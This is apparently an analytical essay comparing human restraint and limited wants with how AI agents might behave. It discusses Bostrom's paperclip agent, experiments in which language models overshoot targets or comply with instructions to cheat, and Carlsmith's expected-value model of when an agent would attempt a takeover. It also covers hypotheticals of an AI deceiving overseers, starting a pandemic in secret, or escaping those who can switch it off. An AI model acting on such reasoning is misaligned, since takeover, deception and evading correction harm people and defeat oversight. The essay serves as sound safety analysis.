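People often don't stop where they think they should. When Griffiths presented his ideas, Robert Axelrod asked him about people who eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it is bad for them. Griffiths answered that he didn't claim that limits on computation explain every such case. Appetite is one of the clearest examples of a limited want, since a meal ends hunger. But evolution set the limit in a world with far less sugar, and many people now feel full only after eating more than is healthy.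 So even a limited want may not lead to moderate behaviour once circumstances change.

The survey question also covers only the respondent's own life. Someone who could live happily on $10 million might still have a use for $100 billion, such as eradicating malaria. Personal needs are limited because one person can eat only so many meals, but goals for the world take far more resources to satisfy, if they can be satisfied at all. An AI agent has no bodily needs, so any limit on its wants will have to come from its designers or its training.

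### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

Bostrom argued in 2012 that giving an AI a limited goal may not limit its behaviour. In a passage that Crawford quotes, he imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that all 32 meet the specification, because the goal doesn't limit how sure the agent tries to be that it has succeeded. Each new test brings much less benefit than the last, but the agent will keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has higher expected utility.

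The argument depends on how much utility the agent loses by running tests. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, so that its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. This probability is 0.999, and another test would raise it to 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009. If running the test loses no utility, an expected-utility maximiser runs it. If running the test loses 0.01, the maximiser doesn't run it, because its expected utility would fall from 0.999 to 0.9899. A satisficer content with a 0.99 chance of success doesn't consider the test in either case, because its chance is already high enough.

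So Bostrom's agent keeps testing only if tests use very few resources or none. Suppose an agent starts with 0.9 confidence and every test removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. Successive tests are then worth 0.09, 0.009, 0.0009 and so on. If the resources used by each test count as a loss of 0.01, the agent runs one test and stops at 0.99. If they count as a loss of 0.00001, it runs four and stops at 0.99999. Like the tenant's standard, the stopping point depends on how much is lost by continuing, and a more powerful agent would presumably lose less with each test.

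The same numbers are reassuring in one respect, because an agent at 0.999 can gain at most 0.001 from anything it might still do, including taking over the world. Any drawback greater than 0.001 would be enough to deter it, whereas an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no such limit on its gains. This fits Tarsney's view that even nearly absolute power may not tempt an agent whose prospects are already very good.

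However, a drawback gives an agent a reason to stop only if it matters by the agent's own standards. An agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips doesn't care about the electricity it uses, or about the people who need that electricity. Crawford quotes a similar example from Arbital, a wiki largely about AI alignment, in which an AI's only goal is to keep a button pressed. For every plan with a 0.999… probability of success, there is another with a slightly higher probability that uses up the mass and energy of one more star. Losing a star would be a disaster for anyone who lived near it, but the AI wouldn't count the loss against the plan unless it had another use for the star.

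### Whether anyone would build such an agent

Crawford replies that nobody has an economic reason to build such a system. A paperclip maker doesn't need to verify its paperclips repeatedly, and devoting a star to a button would be a terrible return on investment. He argues that the AI systems people have an incentive to build are those that understand concepts like return on investment. Even the owner of a real paperclip factory would want to make a profit and wouldn't want to flood the market.

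This is a strong reply to the examples taken literally, since a customer who has ordered 32 paperclips will not pay for a hundredth inspection. But the reply is weaker when the harm falls on people other than the builder. A factory owner who pays for electricity has a reason to use less of it, but much less reason to reduce smoke that drifts over other people's houses. The same would be true of an agent that cared only about its owner's return on investment. Profit is also an open-ended goal, so a profit-seeking agent would stop making paperclips when the market was full and then look for something else to sell. Crawford advises against giving any sufficiently advanced AI an unbounded goal, and says that resource and efficiency constraints should apply to everything it does. So he relies on builders choosing limited goals as well as on their wish to avoid waste.

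An agent that is satisfied with 0.99 would skip the extra tests, but satisficing only limits how long it looks for a plan, not how drastic the plan can be. Crawford reports Arbital's objection that an AI which optimises only mildly might create another that optimises strongly. He compares this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who didn't want to flood the room, but got lazy and left the job to a magical servant that fetched as much water as it could. A satisficer might accept the plan "make the paperclips and check them once", but it might also accept "build a machine that will do anything to get 32 paperclips made".

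Crawford dismisses this objection as "piling speculation on top of speculation." He is probably right about paperclips, because an agent that takes the first adequate plan should find a simple one long before it considers designing a more powerful machine. The objection is more serious for hard tasks. If the agent has to cure a disease with a probability of 0.99, no simple plan may be good enough, and the few plans that are could all involve enormous resources or a much stronger AI. A satisficer held to such a high standard could then behave much like a maximiser.

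Delegation itself is plausible. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* lists it, along with choosing tools and deciding when to stop, among the ordinary ways an agent uses limited resources to pursue a goal. Whether an agent delegates safely depends on what else it wants. If it also had limited goals concerning, say, electricity use and the safety of bystanders, it would have a reason to check how a helper would affect both before setting it to work.

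### What makes existing agents stop

Agents built on language models often stop because of a limit set from outside. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an agent reasons, uses a tool, observes the result and repeats until it completes the task or reaches a bound, such as a maximum number of turns, a time limit or a budget. Without an effective bound, the agent can keep calling the model and its tools indefinitely. These bounds limit the agent's means, so they resemble the shopkeeper's exhaustion more than her colleague's contentment. An agent that could do better with more turns would have a reason to get the bound raised, if it could.

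Some agents don't seem to satisfice even when they could. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents which can judge whether their evidence is useful rarely use those judgements to decide when to stop searching. The experiments relied mainly on small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. When the prompt mentioned a limit on the number of steps, these models answered when they reached the limit, whatever it was. One of them stopped earlier when allowed to answer without evidence, but its decision to stop still didn't depend on the evidence. When the prompt included a stopping rule, only a larger model, Qwen3-32B, stopped partly on the basis of its own judgements. The results show that an agent can keep searching despite judging that it has no reason to, though even larger systems may do better.

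More capable agents come closer to Bostrom's example. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents worked on programs that play video games, including *StarCraft II* and *Civilization*. In seven of nine models, the agent usually finished by re-evaluating a program it had not changed, mostly under starting conditions it had already tried. This is the pointless re-testing that Bostrom described, except that the agents then stopped. Astra, a model outside those nine, never stopped after a failed set of checks. It edited its program and tested it again each time, and it won all 19 of its final games.

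It is hard to say whether these agents stopped because they had enough. Many sessions ended before the program's performance had reached a ceiling, typically after an amount of work characteristic of the model. Most of these agents still had room in their working memory, so that limit did not force them to stop. *Compiled Agency* calls the typical amount of work an "effective transcript budget", which predicts when sessions end, but does not claim to identify the cause. The cause could be a habit from training. If so, the agents stopped neither because they were satisfied nor because they had run out of means, and human psychology offers little help in predicting how the stopping point would change in a new model.

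### Language models with a target to keep

A more direct test is to ask an agent to keep something at the right amount and see whether it does. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, two of the smaller commercial language models of 2024. The idea came from biology. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) explains that organisms have to keep their internal conditions stable, a process called homeostasis, and that too much of something can harm the function it was supposed to serve, as when an animal that needs food to live eats without limit.

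The experiments were simple simulations in which a model read a few numbers at each step and replied with how much to harvest or consume. In one task, it harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew more slowly when little remained. In another, it had to keep one quantity near a target despite random changes. A third task had two such quantities, each with a target of 100. In the last, the model divided up to ten units per step between two resources. Each additional unit of a resource earned less reward than the one before, so the best policy was to collect both. The model received its rewards as text after every step. Each run lasted 100 steps, and each model did ten runs per task.

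Both models largely succeeded when they had one target, but when they had two, they sometimes started well and then went far past a target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to 100 for about 40 steps, then let one climb until it finished 227 above its target. In another, it raised its consumption of one resource five units at a time, with occasional interruptions, from 15 units per step to 325 by the end. The quantity finished 10,978 above a target of 100.

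The models failed differently on the task with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting its ten units fairly evenly, then gave all ten to one resource at every step from the eleventh onwards. It finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other, when an even split would have given it 615 of each. Performance improved when the prompt said that balancing the two was beneficial, but GPT-4o mini still finished one such run with totals of 125 and 1,105. The failures were less extreme in the potato task. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the stock to regrow well, while GPT-4o mini harvested too little and in one run kept repeating a cycle of two, three and four potatoes.

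It is unclear how often the models failed, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates or average scores. Their tables contain excerpts chosen to illustrate failures, and they say that some runs succeeded throughout. Pihlakas and colleagues argue that averages would hide the pattern, since failures begin at different steps and may affect either resource. That is a good reason not to average the runs, but they could still have counted how many of each model's ten runs failed. The abstract of *BioBlue* says that the failures "emerge reliably", but *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) says that models "occasionally flip" into this behaviour. The blueprint proposes further research, including an automatic measure of how often and how early such flips occur.

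Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the failures resemble those of "runaway optimisers", meaning agents that pursue one quantity without limit. But the models lost reward by overshooting, and Pihlakas notes that the model ignored the rewards when they became negative. A competent maximiser of reward would have gone back to the target. The researchers suggest self-imitation as one explanation, in which a language model increasingly continues the pattern of its own recent actions instead of following its instructions. The run that ended at 325 fits this explanation well, because a sequence rising by fives is easy for a text predictor to continue.

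They also suggest that reinforcement learning may leave models with a default assumption that more is better, or that training may simply add up the scores for different objectives. If ten units of one resource and none of the other score the same as five of each, training does not reward balance. The good results with a single target count against a general assumption that more is better, which should have caused trouble there too. Self-imitation is not a full explanation either, since the single-target runs also gave the models plenty of past actions to copy.

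The cause matters for any comparison with people, because a model that overshoots by repeating itself doesn't have an unlimited want and may not have a want at all in the human sense. An agent that kept letting water into a reservoir would still flood the valley, whether it wanted more water or was stuck in a pattern. The experiments also weaken Crawford's argument a little. He expects useful AI systems to understand when more effort isn't worth it, but these models seemed to understand their targets for dozens of steps and still went past them.

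Both models are now old, and the February 2026 revision of *BioBlue* covers no others. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open how reasoning models, which undergo more reinforcement learning, would behave on the same tasks. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) has some evidence on newer models from a stock-trading simulation. They generally kept to an assigned goal better than older models, but conditioning them on earlier messages could still make them drift from it. This suggests that a model's own history could remain a problem in long tasks. But the experiment tested whether agents keep to a goal, and an agent can keep perfectly to a goal that has no finishing point.

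## Restraint: conscience, approval and fear of consequences

An agent that always wants more may still decline to get it by force or fraud. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She might leave the money alone because she thinks stealing is wrong, because she expects the police to catch her, or because she likes her job and is content with her salary. Her behaviour looks the same in all three cases until her circumstances change. If the company stops checking its accounts, an employee who was only afraid will take the money. If the company halves her salary, an employee who was only content may take it. An employee who thinks stealing is wrong still has the same reason not to steal after either change.

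An AI agent might share one of these reasons for honesty and lack the others, so anyone who treats human honesty as evidence about AI needs to know which reason makes people honest.

### The four parts of the decision

Carlsmith uses four factors to compare an agent's best plan for gaining power in a way nobody intended with its best alternative. Satisfaction is how good the agent finds the alternative, which for an employee who could steal $10 million means carrying on with her job. Ambition is how much the agent wants what success would bring. If the theft succeeds, the employee gets the money and a life on the run under a false name, which may appeal to her much less than the money alone. Inhibition is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do, in this case lying and stealing. Failure aversion is how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails. For the employee,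 these range from an unnoticed failure to get into the system to going to prison. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith listed the chance of success as a fifth factor.

Suppose an AI agent values its best honest option at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average. That is less than 60, so the agent refrains even if it has no conscience. If the chance is 90 per cent, an attempt is worth 90 on average, and the agent refrains only if its aversion to the acts involved exceeds 30.

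More generally, let p be the chance of success, and let H, S and F be the values of the honest option, success and failure. An agent that maximises expected value refrains when its inhibition is greater than pS + (1 − p)F − H. In the example, an agent with no inhibition prefers a takeover once its chance of success passes 60 per cent. The table shows the inhibition needed to stop the agent at different odds, first when failure is worth 0 and then when it is worth −100, perhaps because the developers would delete the agent.

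| Chance of success | Inhibition needed if failure is worth 0 | Inhibition needed if failure is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | none |
| 70% | more than 10 | none |
| 90% | more than 30 | more than 20 |
| 99% | more than 39 | more than 38 |

A strong fear of failure is enough to stop the agent at 70 per cent, even without conscience, but makes almost no difference at 99 per cent.

Carlsmith's earlier essay counts inhibition only when the takeover succeeds. This raises the threshold at a 90 per cent chance of success from 30 to about 33, because 0.9 × (100 − 33.3) is 60. It seems more natural to count an aversion to lying whether or not the takeover succeeds, since an agent whose plot fails has still told the lies. The two versions differ little when success is likely.

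Suppose three people share the agent's values and have a 50 per cent chance of success. One has no conscience, one has an aversion of 20 and one has an aversion of 50. All three refrain, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour. If their chance rises to 90 per cent, the first two go ahead and the third still refrains. So when people have no realistic chance of great power, we can learn little about their inhibition from their restraint.

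### How restraint holds up as an agent gets stronger

Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed, and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. He calls the equivalents for AI option control, which means shaping what an agent can do, and motivation control, which means shaping what it wants. He thinks people who work on AI safety focus too much on extremes, such as an AI they could trust with any amount of power. We don't require other people to be that trustworthy, and he doubts that any of us would be.

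In his view, the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover assumes an AI strong enough to take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI doesn't need to worry about failing. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can probably find a way to take over that it doesn't mind. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

Suppose the agent in the example has an aversion of 50 to lying, and its surest plan for a takeover requires lies. The plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 90 − 50 = 40, and the agent prefers its honest option. Then it discovers that it could take over by exploiting gaps in the law, which has an 80 per cent chance of success and to which its aversion is only 5. That plan is worth 75, so the agent chooses it, even though its aversion to lying has not changed.

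An aversion also has to be the right strength. Carlsmith warns that if it is too weak, the AI may decide to lie when enough is at stake, and if it is too strong, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. The right strength depends on the agent's ambition. In the example, an aversion of 50 would stop a lying takeover even if success were certain, because the agent would gain only 40. If the agent valued a takeover at 200, an aversion of 50 would be far too weak to stop it.

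Carlsmith also distinguishes an objection to an act from a dislike of an outcome. An agent that wants to minimize the total number of lies may tell one lie to prevent five. An agent that objects to lying refuses to tell a lie now, even if it foresees that refusing will lead it to tell five later. More control over the world would help the first agent reduce the number of lies, but the second agent's objection gives it no reason to want control.

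### What people do when a lie is safe

To measure inhibition in people, researchers need a situation in which participants can gain by doing wrong and nobody can punish them for it. Economists and psychologists often ask each participant to roll a die in private and report the number, and they typically pay more for higher numbers. Any one report might be true, so the researchers can't prove that anyone lied, but they can estimate how much lying there was overall because honest reports of a fair die average 3.5.

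Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this general kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the payment equals the number reported, this corresponds to an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone told the truth and 6 if everyone lied to earn the most. People were about as honest when researchers multiplied the payments by as much as 500.

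This is strong evidence that fear of punishment is not the only thing that keeps people honest. However, an average of 4.1 doesn't mean that each person is mostly honest, because the average would be the same if a quarter of people always claimed a six and the rest never lied.

Abeler and colleagues conclude that people mainly tell the truth because they want to be honest and to look honest to others. A person who reports a six knows that it looks a little suspicious, even though nobody can prove she lied. In Carlsmith's terms, looking dishonest is a bad outcome, and a person who cared only about that would lie if nobody could form an opinion of her. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a finding by Cohn and colleagues that people cheat about three times as much when they deal with a machine as with another person. This fits a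 concern for other people's opinions, although some participants may have thought that cheating a machine hurt nobody.

Conscience also seems to restrain people less when they can do wrong less explicitly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people one to six cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Other participants had to leave the reporting to a machine. When they had to state which number it should report for each possible roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they trained it by choosing one of three sets of example data, about half chose the honest set. When they only had to set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full accuracy. In a second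 experiment, people could choose whether to use the machine, and the results were very similar among those who did.

The researchers had predicted that people would cheat more when they could avoid spelling out the lie. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, and moving it a single notch towards profit counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers used the average number reported instead of these categories. Honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who had to state every false number, which the researchers had not expected.

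These participants behaved rather like the agent that objects to lying and finds another route. Many people who would presumably not have typed a false number themselves were willing to turn a dial that would produce one. If human inhibition has gaps like this when a few cents are at stake, a similar inhibition in an AI would not by itself be very reassuring.

Inhibition may also weaken as a person gains power, whereas the example above assumes that it stays the same. *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) proposed that having power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act more freely on impulse, while lacking power makes them attend to threats and hold back. On this theory, someone with an aversion of 40 while she is weak might have an aversion of only 20 once she is strong. She would then go ahead at 90 per cent odds, although her earlier aversion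 would have stopped her. Studies of ordinary people would therefore overestimate how far conscience restrains the powerful.

Later research on the psychology of power has a mixed record of replication. The best-known failure concerns "power posing", the idea that holding an expansive posture for a few minutes makes people feel powerful and take more risks. Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported this effect in 2010 in an experiment with 42 people. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 people. Those who held expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but they took no more risks. This result doesn't refute the theory of Keltner and his colleagues, because holding a pose is very different from running a company or a country. But researchers can't give people great power in a laboratory, so they often use weak substitutes, such as asking participants to remember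 a time when they were in charge. The theory gives a plausible reason to expect power to weaken inhibition, but the experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

### How Approval Reward would work

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects future AI systems to be ruthless, but he accepts that people who share this view need to explain why humans often aren't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) proposes that a signal in the human brain, which he calls Approval Reward, restrains people by making them care so much about what others think, even when they are alone.

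Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain learns partly through reinforcement learning, using built-in signals such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Approval Reward would be another such signal. It is strongest when a person is dealing with someone else, whom Byrnes calls Zoe, and they are paying attention to each other. The person feels good when Zoe seems to feel good and bad when she seems to feel bad, so the person wants Zoe to like them and what they are doing. The signal then spreads to similar situations, including those in which Zoe is absent and the person only imagines what she would think.

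Byrnes contrasts this with an ordinary reward for good behaviour. Suppose a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes argues that the robot would come to want someone to notice it following the rules, which it could also achieve by deception, rather than to take pride in following them. The button responds only to what the programmer can see, whereas Human Approval Reward, in Byrnes's account, responds to a person's own thoughts and plans. A woman who considers cheating Zoe pictures Zoe's reaction and immediately feels bad, so the plan becomes unpleasant to think about whatever her chances of getting away with it.

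In Carlsmith's terms, this is a source of inhibition. It could also increase satisfaction, because people take pride in living decently, and strengthen failure aversion, because exposure brings disgrace. If Byrnes is right, an agent without Approval Reward would lack much more than a conscience. But he also believes Approval Reward makes people seek status and credit, so it could increase ambition as well as restraint.

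### Long plans and changing values

Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain why people find certain kinds of planning suspicious. A person who saves money for three months to buy a car seems to accept something unpleasant now for a reward later. Byrnes thinks she usually gets a reward straight away, because she is proud of saving and tells her friends about it, or imagines telling them. Similarly, an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years has never experienced being a doctor, so something has to motivate him now. Byrnes thinks this is almost always the approval he receives or imagines.

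If most people need approval for the first step of a long plan, they will be suspicious of anyone who takes such a step without it. Byrnes gives the example of earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. He says people who first hear of the idea usually assume that the person really wants the job for its perks and status. The suspicion fades within a community that admires the practice. An agent without Approval Reward could choose the first step simply because of what it expected to happen years later, however strange or shocking the step looked to people.

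The account also offers a reason why people accept changes in their own values. If an agent plans but has no feelings about its own desires, Byrnes expects it to do what Bostrom predicted and try to keep its final goals unchanged so that it can achieve them. But people do have such feelings, and they often want to want different things. Someone may dislike homework and wish she enjoyed it, or want sweets and wish she didn't.

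Byrnes thinks that such wishes mostly come from Approval Reward. The desires that people endorse in themselves are roughly those that would impress their friends and heroes if their friends and heroes could read their minds. If a person's friends admire her for growing and changing her mind, she will welcome changes in what she wants. But Byrnes grants that approval can hold values in place to a small extent, because what a person values affects whom she admires. He adds that someone who wants to impress a real person next year has an ordinary goal about the future, which gives her the usual reason to keep it.

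### What is hypothesis, and why reinforcement learning might leave it out

Much of this is conjecture about the brain. Byrnes traces Approval Reward to hypothesised small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, and he says nobody has fully worked out how the signal operates in humans. His claims that it probably fires thousands of times a day and that it explains most saving and studying are estimates from everyday observation. A saver might instead be looking forward to the car, or following a habit her parents taught her. In the die-roll experiments, people stayed fairly honest when nobody could catch them. This fits his account, but it would equally fit a learned dislike of lying that has nothing to do with imagined approval.

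Byrnes's argument about AI depends less on the details. He says that agents built on reinforcement learning will have no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately put it into the reward function, and he sees little reason to expect this by default. The reward functions in published research almost always depend on behaviour and its results, and nobody knows how to write one that would work like human approval. Even if programmers had a full description of the human version, it might develop differently in an AI that didn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, among other people. Companies might also leave Approval Reward out for competitive reasons. Byrnes treats language models separately because they learn some of the behaviour typical of Approval Reward from human text.

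This argument shows that we should not assume an agent built on reinforcement learning has human-like approval motives, but it doesn't show that the agent would lack every form of restraint. A programmer can give an agent a large penalty for breaking a particular rule without copying anything in the human brain. Byrnes would reply with the robot example, in which the robot learns to avoid detection when the penalty depends on what the programmer notices. That reply is convincing when the agent can tell whether someone is checking, but weaker when the program itself detects every violation, as it can with the rules of chess.

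It is also unclear whether copying Approval Reward would make an AI safe. In a discussion below the essay, one reader worried that an AI might fool people to win their approval, or modify itself to get the reward in some other way. Another said he had switched from imagining the approval of an abstract judge to imagining that of a fictional character he chose. He said he had once been "pathologically selfless" and now felt pride in doing things that benefited himself. This is one person's account of his own mind, but an AI that could choose its imagined audience could escape restraint in the same way. Byrnes says he also has strong concerns about whether Approval Reward would work in very advanced AI.

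### Whether conscience supports institutions or the other way round

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why laws and customs hold. He argues that no system of checks could cope if everyone who guards weapons, counts votes or writes tax-collection software were looking for a way to cheat, because the checkers would be cheating too. In his view, societies work because something like 99 per cent of people want to follow norms for their own sake and are willing to go to some trouble to punish the rest. He points out that giving a good constitution to a corrupt country where people don't trust each other doesn't quickly make it work like Switzerland.

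Matthew Barnett, who favours giving AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to own property, gave almost the opposite explanation in an online exchange with Byrnes. Byrnes later based this part of his essay on that exchange. Barnett argued that people rarely plot against each other because customs and institutions have evolved to punish plotting, so it rarely benefits them. He said that when a form of cheating starts to work, it spreads, and gave the example of students cheating with ChatGPT. He expected schools to respond by changing the rules, perhaps by requiring students to work under supervision.

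Barnett didn't deny that people feel bound by norms, but he argued that humans adopted property rights and contract law because these made cooperation easier, and only then came to feel a personal duty to respect them. He thought the motives built into human biology, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10, were more basic. If social motives arise because they solve problems of cooperation, rational AI agents that face similar problems should acquire similar motives.

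He illustrated this with an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it steals, people may shut it down, and then it will make no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy or make them openly. The AI has no conscience, but it has reasons not to steal. In Carlsmith's terms, property rights give it satisfaction and the threat of shutdown gives it failure aversion.

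Byrnes replied that he never even considers theft or murder, rather than weighing them up and concluding that they wouldn't benefit him, and he suspected that the same was true of Barnett. He thought that someone who studied crime as seriously as people study a profession would find profitable opportunities with a negligible risk of getting caught. He mentioned a former boss, whom he described as a high-functioning sociopath, who later became head of research at a major American university. One career can't show how often dishonesty succeeds, and Byrnes acknowledged that many sociopaths are in prison.

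Carlsmith draws a more useful distinction between rejecting a plan and never thinking of it. He imagines a sociopath who feels no guilt and would be glad of the money, but who never thinks of robbing his elderly neighbour. Much of people's restraint may come from not thinking of such plans. This may restrain an AI agent much less, because developers want agents that search widely for ways to achieve a goal.

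The two also disagreed about bargaining. Barnett cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that conflicting aims aren't enough to explain why rational parties go to war, and that they do so when bargaining breaks down. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that would profit if a pandemic killed the people it had to work with. It might start one in secret, but it could hardly bargain openly over whether to do so without committing extortion. He supposed that the AI could double its wealth but had a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If getting caught meant losing everything, its wealth would average 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present level. An AI that cared only about its average wealth would go ahead, but one that valued every doubling equally would not, because no gain could make up for the risk of having nothing. So whether an AI without a conscience would start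 the pandemic depends on how it values its wealth and how good the police are at catching it.

Most people probably have some inhibition and also respond to incentives, in proportions that vary with the situation. People in the die-roll studies gave up money even though nobody could punish them, which incentives alone can't easily explain. But many students started to cheat once a convenient tool appeared. Conscience alone doesn't easily explain that change, although Byrnes could answer that their friends had stopped disapproving.

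For AI, it matters more whether an agent that keeps a rule because it benefits from doing so will still keep it once the benefit is gone. Barnett's account of cheating suggests that many people do not. He accepted that humans will have less power to retaliate as AI systems take over more of the economy, but he argued that AI systems will also have less reason to harm them, just as people today have little reason to harm hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in their way. That is true, but an agent with no inhibition needs very little reason when harming them is almost certain to succeed. If it values its honest option at 60, success at 61 and failure at 0, a 99 per cent chance of success is worth 60.39, slightly more than the honest option.

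Barnett also suggested that AI systems might protect weaker agents because they expect newer AI systems to overtake them, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. Byrnes objected that it is misleading to speak of norms among agents that don't care about norms for their own sake. Such agents would need rules that no agent or alliance of agents, including the enforcers, could profit from breaking. An AI that feared its successors might also do better by preventing anyone from building them.

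### The same dishonest instructions for people and machines

Köbis and colleagues compared people and AI systems by giving both the same instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for agents who would report die rolls on their behalf. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The study found no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. The researchers then paid 975 other people to follow the instructions and gave the same instructions to the language model GPT-4. They later repeated the test with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

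People and machines overwhelmingly complied when they were instructed to report honestly. When they were told to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, about half of the human agents refused, although refusing lost them money. The machines, including the later models, overwhelmingly complied. Responses to requests for partial cheating were less consistent, perhaps because the requests were often unclear. The researchers also tested a tax evasion scenario, in which cheating harmed others. They concluded overall that machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions.

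Köbis and colleagues had expected this because people feel moral discomfort when they obey such an instruction and machines do not. Obedience was safe and profitable for the human participants, so their refusals are good evidence of inhibition, or at least of concern about the researchers' opinion. The models' obedience is harder to compare with this, because they had no use for the money and were carrying out a user's scheme. The experiment shows that they lacked an effective objection to cheating for someone else, but not that they would cheat to get something for themselves. They may also have treated a request to report sixes in a game for a few cents as harmless, though that explanation is less plausible for tax evasion. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

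The researchers also tried several guardrails, which were added instructions meant to stop the models from cheating, but the models often cheated anyway. A strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating worked best when it appeared alongside the user's own instructions, but even then it usually only reduced cheating. Such bans are also the hardest guardrail to use widely, because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. Without such a ban, about half of the human agents refused to cheat.

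## Differences between people and between AI systems

When Köbis and colleagues told people to report a six on every roll of a die, about half refused. Someone who predicts that AI agents will behave "like humans" would have to say which half they mean. People range from those who turn down promotions to those who become tyrants, so there is often no single human pattern that we could expect to find in an AI.

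One reply to this argument from variety is that the share of people who are ruthless could perhaps still help us predict the share of AI agents that will be. A car insurer can't tell which drivers will crash, but it knows roughly how many will. But the insurer's forecast works because next year's drivers come from much the same population as last year's. The share of ruthless people depends on human genes, families and societies, and AI systems don't come from that population.

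### How much people differ in wanting power

Power usually comes with money, status or freedom, so a person's career rarely reveals whether they want power itself. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, designed an online experiment without these attractions, with 1,800 people in six countries. In each of ten rounds, participants chose between giving two strangers 2,000 points each and giving one of them 3,000 and the other an amount that varied by round. From these choices, the researchers worked out an unequal split that each participant liked as much as the equal one. Participants could then give up points either to choose between these two splits for a new pair of strangers or to have someone else choose. Because they liked both splits equally and chose in private, all they could gain by choosing was being the one who decided.

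The researchers found such a pair of splits for 1,514 people, of whom 41.4 per cent gave up points to keep the choice, 18.8 per cent gave up points to avoid it and 39.8 per cent did neither. People who wanted the choice more tended to care less about equality and to view authoritarian government more favourably. Men and women did not differ, which counts slightly against Pinker's contrast between the sexes, although deciding how to split points is very different from ruthless conquest.

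People also differ in what they do with power. *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment in which two players each started with $12.30, and one of them could spend up to $2 on the power to change the other's earnings. The more she spent, the more she could change them. In some rounds she could only raise her partner's earnings, and in others she could only lower them. Of the whole sample, 28 per cent bought power but never lowered their partner's earnings, 10 per cent bought it but never raised them, and 37 per cent did each at least once. The other 24 per cent bought power at most once. Gidseg calls this last group selfish, but when its members did buy power, they always used it to help, and they made the largest changes of any group.

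Many of Gidseg's participants bought more power than they used, and many paid as much to control a partner's worthless points as to control real money. She concludes that they valued having the choice, and that people who dislike power are very rare. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found many more such people, perhaps because their participants could pay to avoid power. In Gidseg's game, anyone who disliked power could avoid it for free by not buying any.

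Lammers and colleagues (2016) studied whether people want powerful positions for influence over others or for autonomy, which means freedom from the influence of others. In nine studies across Europe, the United States and India, people wanted power more when they experienced it as autonomy, but not when they experienced it as influence. Gaining autonomy also satisfied their desire for power, while gaining influence did not. Autonomy cannot explain why 41.4 per cent of the participants in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment paid to decide for strangers, since the choice gave them no extra control over their own lives. But the two findings are compatible if people mainly want to run their own lives and many also enjoy a little influence.

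The finding about autonomy would be much less reassuring in an AI agent than it seems in people. Someone who only wants to be left alone wants something limited and doesn't need vast power to get it. An employee, for example, can become free of her boss by finding another job. But an AI agent could become free of human influence only by escaping the people who can correct it or switch it off.

### Ruthlessness as well as restraint

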